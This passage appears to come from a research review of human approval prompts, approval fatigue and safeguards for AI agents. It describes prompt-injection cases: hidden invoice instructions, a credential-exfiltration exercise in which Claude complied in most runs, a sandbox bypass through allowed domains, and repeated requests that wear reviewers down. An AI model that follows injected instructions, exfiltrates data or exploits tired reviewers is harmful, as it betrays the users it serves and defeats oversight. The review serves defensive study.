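Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to help reviewers remember the user's restriction and see what happened earlier. It shows the original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. A short statement above the buttons connects the pending call to earlier events. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the logged events behind the statement. The screen does not label the call as a violation, so the reviewer still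 has to compare it with the restriction.

The information comes from software that records the agent's calls and tracks which data went into each file, never from the agent's own account. Quoting only the original restriction could mislead a reviewer if the user has since changed their mind, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often saw people do during a task, so a client would also have to include later instructions.

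### How often people approved harmful calls

To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each participant used one of four interfaces and decided whether to approve twelve calls, six legitimate and six harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks took up to twelve steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing.

The conventional prompt briefly described the action. A second version added the exact arguments. A third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of events. The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the pending call.

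| Interface | Harmful calls approved | Legitimate calls approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved 66 of 120 harmful calls with the conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with the Ledger. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since switching from the conventional prompt to the log accounted for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points. The log added both the user's restriction and the history of events, so the study cannot show how much each helped. The conventional prompt might do somewhat better in practice, because a real user may remember a restriction that it leaves out.

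The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. Participants approved 39 harmful calls with the log and 29 with the Ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the Ledger reduced the approval rate for harmful calls by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The Ledger probably helps, but with only 20 people per interface, the result is also compatible with no effect. Participants using the Ledger decided about five seconds faster and answered slightly more questions about the situation correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), though the accuracy difference was also uncertain.

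The Ledger did not help with the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a connection across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 harmful calls in these cases with either interface. The researchers suspect that a single statement is too compressed for such cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation. People using the Ledger also approved 7 of 40 harmful calls with local violations, even though the evidence was in the call itself.

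The median decision took twice as long with the Ledger as with the conventional prompt, an extra 17 seconds. For someone who answers a hundred prompts a day, that would add up to almost half an hour. Participants also rated both detailed interfaces as much more demanding.

Participants also approved fewer legitimate calls with the Ledger, 103 of 120 compared with 110 with the conventional prompt. This loss matters more in normal use, where harmful calls are rare, than in the study, where half the calls were harmful. If one call in a thousand were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about 190 more legitimate calls with the Ledger for each additional attack they stopped. In practice, people would probably become less suspicious and refuse fewer calls of both kinds.

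The study may well overstate how alert people are, because its participants only had to review calls, and half of those calls were harmful. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers came across one dangerous command while coding, and only 13.6% caught it.

### Blocking harmful calls automatically

The volunteers saw correct information about earlier steps. In real use, software has to find that information, and a reviewer won't see any connection it misses. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested their monitor without people. The monitor compares each consequential call with the user's restriction and the recorded history, then classifies the call as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the history is incomplete, and so treats missing evidence as a reason for caution.

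The researchers ran two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 24 harmful scenarios and 24 matching harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times with the monitor blocking violations and unknowns, and five times with every call approved. With every call approved, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of their 120 harmful runs. With the monitor blocking, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

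In a separate test at 120 points where the agent was about to break a restriction, the monitor recognised 107 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It recognised 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones, so cumulative violations are harder for software as well as for people.

The researchers then tested the monitor with parts removed. It caught 60.0% of cumulative violations without the links between files and their sources, and 20.0% without any record of earlier steps. Removing the comparison with the user's restriction lowered the figure to 37.5% and raised false alarms from 4.2% to 12.5%, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for knowing what the user has forbidden. The method is therefore limited when a user sets no restriction, for example by asking only for "the invoice report."

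The monitor depends on a complete record of events. When the researchers hid some events, it recognised 63.8% of cumulative violations, and because it blocked unknown cases, the agents finished only 76.7% of their harmless runs. An MCP client would often have an incomplete record, since it records the calls it sends and the results it receives but cannot observe what a remote server does internally. Attacks adapted to the monitor lowered its detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%, and the researchers warn that a determined attacker might lower it further.

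The researchers suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. This would reserve people's attention for cases where their judgement can change the outcome. The researchers have not yet tested how well people decide such cases.

### When a clearer display makes people overconfident

A well-organised display can also make a wrong decision feel safer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve participants, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. In the first, participants ran live tasks with the agent, such as adding a pizza to an online shopping cart. In the other two, they judged whether answers the agent had already produced were correct. Judging a finished answer differs from approving a tool call, so these results apply to approval only indirectly,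 although finding an error in a record of an agent's work is a similar task.

In the second study, some participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's method looked reasonable. A flowchart of the process seemed to encourage this. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown the flowchart and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, the tasks were not evenly balanced between the two formats.

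For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around that list. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original display. The new interface reduced the average time participants took to correctly identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed. It was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the other, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

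When participants failed to notice that an answer was wrong, their average confidence in their judgement rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but any rise is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure will probably go ahead without looking again or asking a colleague.

The check marks may be part of the explanation. The researchers prepared them by hand to match the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, participants saw a green check mark. In the approval study, where the Ledger drew on recorded events and gave no verdict, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than with the plain log. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the check marks were the reason.

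It still seems wise for an approval prompt to show recorded facts and leave out any reassurance from the agent. Even recorded facts can mislead if the software connects them wrongly. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see how many they catch.

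## What happens when people are asked too often?

Even an accurate approval prompt works only if the person reads it, and agents can ask for approval very often. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a programmer tells a coding agent to "refactor the authentication module", and that one request can lead to dozens of prompts for file changes, commands and calls to outside services. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls approval fatigue.

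The term covers several problems that tend to occur together. People stop noticing a prompt they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. They may answer hastily when a prompt interrupts other work. And when almost every request is harmless, they become less likely to suspect the one that isn't. A client can reduce one of these problems without reducing the others. Making every prompt look different, for example, might slow habituation, but the prompts would still interrupt people's work and nearly all the requests would still be harmless.

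### Habituation, interruption and rarity

People quickly get used to repeated messages and pay less attention to them. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on warnings, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Some of that drop is sensible, because people don't need to keep rereading the same text. But approval prompts keep the same layout while the arguments change, so a person who skips the familiar parts may also miss a new recipient or file name.

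The effect is partly physiological. Neurons respond less to a stimulus each time it recurs, and *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* connects this to "warning fatigue" among computer users. According to *When information security depends on font size*, habituation may also spread to new warnings that resemble notifications people already know. If a client uses one design for all its prompts, the harmless ones can therefore weaken a person's response to a dangerous one.

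For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of an agent meant to save time. Another found it exhausting to read and approve each request. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

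The survey relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour. It also can't separate the effect of interruption from that of habituation, because people who are often interrupted by prompts have also seen many of them.

Most research on the effects of rarity studies people who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

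*How one block of trials influences the next* attributes most of this to a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. When targets are rare, people require more evidence and stop searching sooner, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. This would be reasonable if both errors did equal harm, since a suspicion is usually wrong when almost nothing is harmful. But for an agent with access to private mail, one approved theft can do far more damage than a needless refusal.

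Rarity is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms.

People who supervise agents may also become less alert after an agent completes a task correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent whose output sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 of these defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly between that failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

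*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. Harmful requests are probably at least as rare among the approval prompts that most users see. The low-prevalence effect may differ in size for these prompts, though, because a reviewer has to understand what a tool call will do rather than spot a shape in an image.

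### Earlier evidence from phones and browsers

Software has asked people to make security decisions for decades. In 2011, Android phones displayed an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or location, on the last page before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users, of whom 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the page listed any.

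Three of the ten participants who knew about the permissions volunteered that they used to look at them but had stopped. The list appeared for about 90% of apps, so it did little to help people tell a risky app from an ordinary one. One participant used to worry about apps that asked for her location, but gradually stopped because so many apps asked for it.

Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013. A certificate warning (often called an SSL warning) appears when the browser cannot verify a website's identity.

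| Warning | Continued anyway, Firefox | Continued anyway, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. Later summaries are often more pessimistic. For example, Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings. Laboratory studies of older browsers found rates that high, but when other researchers repeated one of those studies, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

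The differences between warnings are more useful here than the overall rates. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, whereas many certificate warnings were false alarms caused by misconfigured websites. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning at every visit, while Firefox saved the user's exception by default. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common certificate error, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, which were less common. They also dismissed the more common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, though they add that an expired certificate may surprise people more. They advise designers to estimate how often a new warning will appear before introducing it.

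An approval prompt is more like the certificate warning, because it appears often and usually concerns something harmless. It is also less alarming than a browser warning. A browser warning fills the page with advice to turn back, while an agent's prompt is usually just a request to take the next step in a task the user assigned.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't prove it.

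Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who approves 97% of 1,000 prompts refuses 30, at most one of which is harmful. They must refuse the others for different reasons, for example because the agent chose the wrong file or because they changed their mind. If this person missed the harmful request, their approval rate would be 97.1% instead of 97.0%. A perfectly attentive person who refused only harmful requests would approve 99.9%. The rise from 93% to 97% could therefore mean that people pay less attention, or that agents now propose fewer things that users don't want.

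Anthropic also compares single requests with plans. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they do push back on some dialogs. Closer attention may explain the gap in rejection rates, but a plan also contains much more to disagree with than a single command.

Users can also supervise an agent without refusing its requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. This kind of supervision works for file edits, which the user can undo, but is little help once the agent has sent an email.

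Changes in the same person's behaviour over time are better evidence of fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review code changes that AI agents submit to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's early reviews to 36.8% in their late ones, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and the reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for calendar time, so better agents are a less likely explanation. They think habituation under a growing workload best fits the results, though some of the reviewers' added trust may be justified. Reviewing code is slower and more deliberate than answering an approval prompt, and these reviewers still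 did not approve most of the agents' changes.

Some people respond to too many prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some of these users had accepted the risk of a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The approval rate excludes such sessions, and therefore many of the people who are most tired of being asked.

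### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure attention directly, researchers have to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this in an experiment published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

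Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also indicates that the testers would have added little to the reviewer's protection. If a client had run a command only when both the tester and the reviewer approved it, it would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer stopped alone. A second check would have been most useful for the commands the reviewer missed, but testers refused only 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked.

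Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but part of it could also arise if careless testers click through prompts faster and so are overrepresented among those who reach 50. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

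Even at the start of a session, about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Fatigue that builds up within one session cannot explain that, so a short break or a fresh session would probably not have solved the problem. The testers may have brought habits from earlier work with such tools, not understood the command, or not expected anything dangerous in a test environment.

### How far the result carries

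The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad decision would not have harmed them. Some participants in the old browser study felt safe in the laboratory, which suggests that this could have lowered the refusal rate considerably. But people may also take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers would refuse such a command when working on their own code.

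The experiment did not involve prompt injection either. It changed only the text of the approval prompt, so nothing in the testers' work led up to the dangerous command. A real injected action may fit the task better and so be harder to recognise. However, some calls to tool servers, such as sending an email, are easier to judge than the commands that coding agents run.

Anthropic also did not test requests that a client marks as high-risk. The dangerous command arrived in an ordinary prompt, among many harmless ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. If these answers are accurate, people might do much better with a prompt that stands out and appears rarely. But people often overstate how careful they are, so an experiment would have to confirm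 this.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so judging the 89% depends on knowing how often the reviewer blocks harmless calls. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment in the article announcing the automated reviewer as the new default. Willison, who is usually sceptical of defences that rely on a model, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that the reviewer is better than constant prompts. But he pointed to the 11% of commands the reviewer missed, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about prompt injection.

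Other experiments have found higher refusal rates, but a far larger share of their requests was bad. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were harmful, and volunteers shown a conventional prompt refused 45% of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

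This pattern fits the research on rare targets, but it is weak evidence that rarity is the explanation, because the studies also differ in their participants, their tasks and what counts as a bad request. In Yan's study, for example, 30 of 34 people who approved each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users might welcome it.

Yan also tested two designs that asked less often, one in which a model handled some of the actions and one in which participants set standing rules. Participants saw about ten or eleven prompts instead of 18, but they were no stricter. When asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 46.1% of the time in the model design and 66.8% in the standing-rules design, compared with 40.3% among those who saw every prompt. The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, which is too short to show much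 about fatigue, and the designs differed in more than the number of prompts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will use the attention they save to examine the remaining requests.

### When harmful requests keep coming

Even a careful person may eventually approve a harmful request if enough of them arrive. Suppose the person refuses each harmful request with probability p, regardless of earlier answers. The probability of refusing all n requests is pⁿ, so the probability of approving at least one is 1 − pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, that is about 65%.

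| Chance of refusing each request | At least one approved out of 1 | Out of 3 | Out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 86.4% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

To keep the risk below 5% over ten requests, the person would need about a 99.5% chance of refusing each one. The calculation is the same whether the requests come from a single agent that tries again after each refusal or from ten unrelated attacks over a year.

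In practice, a person's answers affect one another. Someone who has just refused a suspicious request may examine the next one more closely, which would slow the rise in risk, at least until their alertness fades. Fatigue would make risk rise faster, because it lowers p with every prompt.

People also differ in what they understand. Suppose nine people in ten always recognise and refuse a certain harmful request, and the tenth never does. The average refusal rate is 90%, but the chance that a randomly chosen person ever approves the request stays at 10%, however often the agent repeats it. The formula therefore suits lapses of attention, which can happen to anyone on any prompt, better than misunderstandings, which the same person is likely to repeat.

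*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a reviewer who at first catches 90% of harmful requests. Without other defences, repeated requests eventually succeeded, but a fixed cap on the number of requests limited the risk. In the simple calculation above, a cap of three would hold the risk at 27% instead of 65%. However, once the agent reaches the cap, the client also refuses harmless calls that still need approval.

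## How can a client ask less often and stay as safe?

When a client stops asking the user to approve a call, something else has to determine whether the call runs. This can be a stored rule, a boundary around the agent, a plan the user has already approved, or a risk threshold. The client stays as safe only if the replacement lets through no more harmful calls than a person answering prompts all day would.

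### Allow rules and "don't ask again"

An allow rule removes every later prompt for the calls it matches, so the risk depends on how much it matches. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had by June 2026 written an allow rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can control almost everything on a computer. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of the users with a rule, about a quarter of active users had one that broad. The practice was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

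A rule that allows any Python command names only one program but permits almost anything, because Python runs whatever code it receives. A few lines can delete a folder, read a password file, send data to a website or start any other program. The client only checks that the command begins with "python", and the rule doesn't limit the code that follows. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" after a harmless test run may therefore have allowed all of these actions. Claude Code's auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again when the user switches modes.

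Allow rules for tool servers have the same weakness. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches the sales folder for prices to answer a product inquiry. The user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home folder. The rule allows both searches because it contains only the tool's name. Some clients can limit a rule to one project, but within that project the tool can still search any folder it has access to.

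Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that runs on the user's side and gives allow rules a narrower scope. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. Each approval sets a boundary in these four dimensions, and a later call runs without a prompt if it falls within a single approved boundary in all four. In the example, the user could allow searches of the sales folder only, and a search of the home folder would trigger a new prompt. Users can also set prohibitions that no allow rule overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

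In tests on 984 sequences of calls based on 13 real MCP servers, ConLeash let 98.3% of the harmless calls run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls and let the other 13 run. The tests did not cover dishonest servers, which are one of the main threats to an agent with many servers.

The 16 participants in one study chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when the permission had a boundary. That should reduce the number of prompts, but it also leaves more permanent permissions in place. Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow permissions after users had widened them. They link the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to an overly broad configuration, which gave the agent write access to live systems during a development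 task. A client could reduce the build-up of permanent permissions by letting unused rules expire.

### Rules that users set before the agent starts

A user could also set rules in advance for whole categories of action. In Yan's experiment, the 35 participants in the standing-rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

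The assistant carried out 148 actions in this group that went beyond the user's request. Only 15 of them ran under an "allow" rule, while participants approved the other 133 when an "ask" rule prompted them. "Never" rules blocked 31 actions without a prompt. Every attempt to read private data went beyond the request, so a "never" rule for that data would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only 10 participants chose one. Participants couldn't have known beforehand that the task wouldn't need private data, and "ask" may have looked like the careful choice.

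The rules led to fewer prompts but saved little time. Participants who used rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including setting them, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved each action, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving should grow over weeks of use, because users set the rules only once.

Category rules also require the client to know each tool's category. Yan had a model sort tools by their names, descriptions and argument lists. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, this sorting failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. The tools had ordinary descriptions, and a server that lied about its tools would probably get more of them past the rule.

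A client could predict users' answers instead of having them write rules. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about when they would let an agent use their data and built a prediction model from the results. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that the model was about 85% accurate on more than seven thousand decisions, and above 94% for its high-confidence predictions. A client could act on those predictions and ask the user about the rest. But accuracy on everyday choices is weak evidence of how the model would handle rare attacks, and a model trained on approvals that people gave by reflex would reproduce them.

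### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what any command can reach, so the client doesn't have to ask about each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the current project folder. A separate program outside the sandbox handles all internet traffic and connects only to approved domains. Commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt. If a command tries to reach a new domain, the user gets a notice and can allow or refuse the connection.

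The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so the client doesn't need to work out what a script will do before running it. This avoids the problem that Weng's prototype had with inspecting commands.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure does not measure harm. It also comes from developers who work largely with files and commands, so the reduction would be smaller for an agent that mostly sends mail and updates calendars.

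The file and network boundaries depend on each other. An agent under an attacker's influence could read secret keys and send them out if its network access were unrestricted. If its file access were unrestricted, it could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

A sandbox can stop an attack that neither the user nor the model recognises. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt listed ordinary setup steps but also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would not have flagged this, because the request contained the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file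 access and outgoing traffic could stop such an attack.

A sandbox can't check whether the user wants a permitted action. An agent can overwrite the wrong files inside the project folder without crossing any boundary. It can also misuse a permitted destination. Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product doesn't work without them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list.

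Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It now treats approval of a domain as permission to do anything possible there. For example, a client that allows a code-hosting site so the agent can read public projects may also be allowing the agent to publish private ones.

Remote tool servers run outside the sandbox. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the user's computer. The closest substitute for a sandbox is to limit what the server's account can do. If an agent's database account can only read, the client can stop asking for approval of database changes, because the database will reject them. The agent can still send out the data it reads, so prompts about outgoing data remain necessary.

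### Approving a plan once

With plan approval, the user reviews the agent's intended steps at the start, and the client then carries them out with few or no further prompts. People seem to read plans, since Anthropic found that users reject 39% of them but only 3% of single requests.

Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes joint planning as a way to agree on requirements and prevent misunderstandings. A developer who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong database is supervising the agent well, but might not notice an attack.

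Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoices that arrived this week. Before opening any mail, the agent proposes a plan to search the mailbox, read the invoices and pay each one, so nothing in the mail can have influenced the plan. If the client then refuses every call outside the plan, an invoice's hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox will fail.

But the plan can't include the account numbers or the amounts, because the agent hasn't read them yet. A forged invoice can supply both, and the resulting payment still fits the approved plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument.

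Legitimate text can also require steps nobody planned. An invoice might refer to a credit note on the supplier's website, and a careful bookkeeper would look it up. Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot specify every permission in advance because new sub-goals come up during the work. The client then has to refuse a useful step or ask about it. If the agent revises the whole plan, it does so with the invoices in its context, so an attacker's text may have shaped the new version. Approving the revision is no safer than answering an ordinary approval prompt, and may be less safe if the user mistakes it for a small correction. Salerno and colleagues recommend keeping existing limits when an agent changes its plan.

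Even the first plan is clean only if the tool descriptions already in the context are.

A client can turn the user's request into rules that ordinary software enforces. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out which tools, files and network addresses a task needs and has the user confirm the list before the first tool call. It then blocks calls on a forbidden list, runs calls on the allowed list and asks the user about everything else. If a call involves several files or addresses, the strictest result applies.

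Zhao and colleagues tested the system with five models. On three benchmarks with instructions hidden in web pages and other content, it stopped every attack, though the models alone had already resisted at least 92.8%. On two benchmarks of attacks through MCP tools, it raised average resistance from 62.1% to 89.5% and from 75.9% to 94.2%, so about one attack in ten still succeeded on the first and one in seventeen on the second.

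### Asking only above a risk threshold

A client can also give every call a risk score and ask only about those above a threshold. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this in November 2026 with 13 tasks and 12 tools. They scored severity from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email, 7 for deleting a file, 8 for running a shell command, and 10 for sending out confidential data.

No people took part in this simulation. A formula gave the probability h that the reviewer catches a harmful call:

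h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of harmless requests per task, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same run. The share of harmful calls the reviewer catches starts at 90%, falls if harmless requests are common, and drops by another 7% of what remains with each earlier request. With 0.57 harmless requests per task, one of the values in the study, the reviewer would catch about 75% of harmful calls at first, 52% after five requests and 36% after ten.

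In the main set-up, ordinary software with fixed rules first blocked any call the user's task didn't require. The client then asked the user to approve any remaining call whose severity reached a threshold, and it could lower that threshold once the agent had read text from outsiders. The simulated attacker was a worst-case model that always obeyed injected instructions and tried every available attack.

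| Ask from severity | After outsider text, ask from | Requests per harmless task | Average harm (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Never | Never | 0 | 0.69 |

Asking only about calls of severity 8 or higher prevented no further harm, because the fixed rules had already blocked every harmful call at that level. The harmful calls that still got through had low severity scores, such as writing a report that the agent was allowed to write but filled with false information. A person could help only if the client asked about these low-severity calls, and asking only after the agent had read outsider text was enough. Asking about them all the time produced more than twice as many requests as in the third row and slightly more harm, because of the simulated reviewer's fatigue.

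This is a reason not to base thresholds on the tool alone. Such thresholds concentrate attention on calls that sound dangerous, which are also the calls fixed rules handle best.

### Capping the number of requests

When Aljumaily and colleagues also removed the fixed rules and relied on the reviewer alone, the attacker got a severe action approved in every run. Even when they switched off fatigue, so that the reviewer caught a steady 90% of harmful calls, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of runs. The formula in the previous section, 1 − pⁿ, gives about the same result for 25 requests.

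The researchers then capped the number of requests in each run.

| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe harmful action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

Without fixed rules, only a very low cap made much difference, and even a single request let a severe action through in about one run in six. With the fixed rules, no severe action succeeded at any cap. A cap of one still lowered the average harm from 0.24 to 0.04, while the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell by about half a percentage point.

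Real tasks may need more approvals than these short ones, in which case a low cap would disrupt them more. A cap also applies to one run at a time, so an attacker who can email the user every day gets a new allowance every day.

All of these results about human review depend on values the researchers assumed, including the 90% starting point, the effect of fatigue and the severity scores. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the simulated reviewer may be far too alert. The exact numbers matter less than the contrast with a fixed rule, which works the same way however many requests came before.

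The researchers tested the fixed rules with real models, but only two small ones. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, and with the rules in place the attack succeeded in 1.3% and 7.7%. Every success came from the same task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a permitted report. These results overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers used the same list of permitted actions to write the rules and to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

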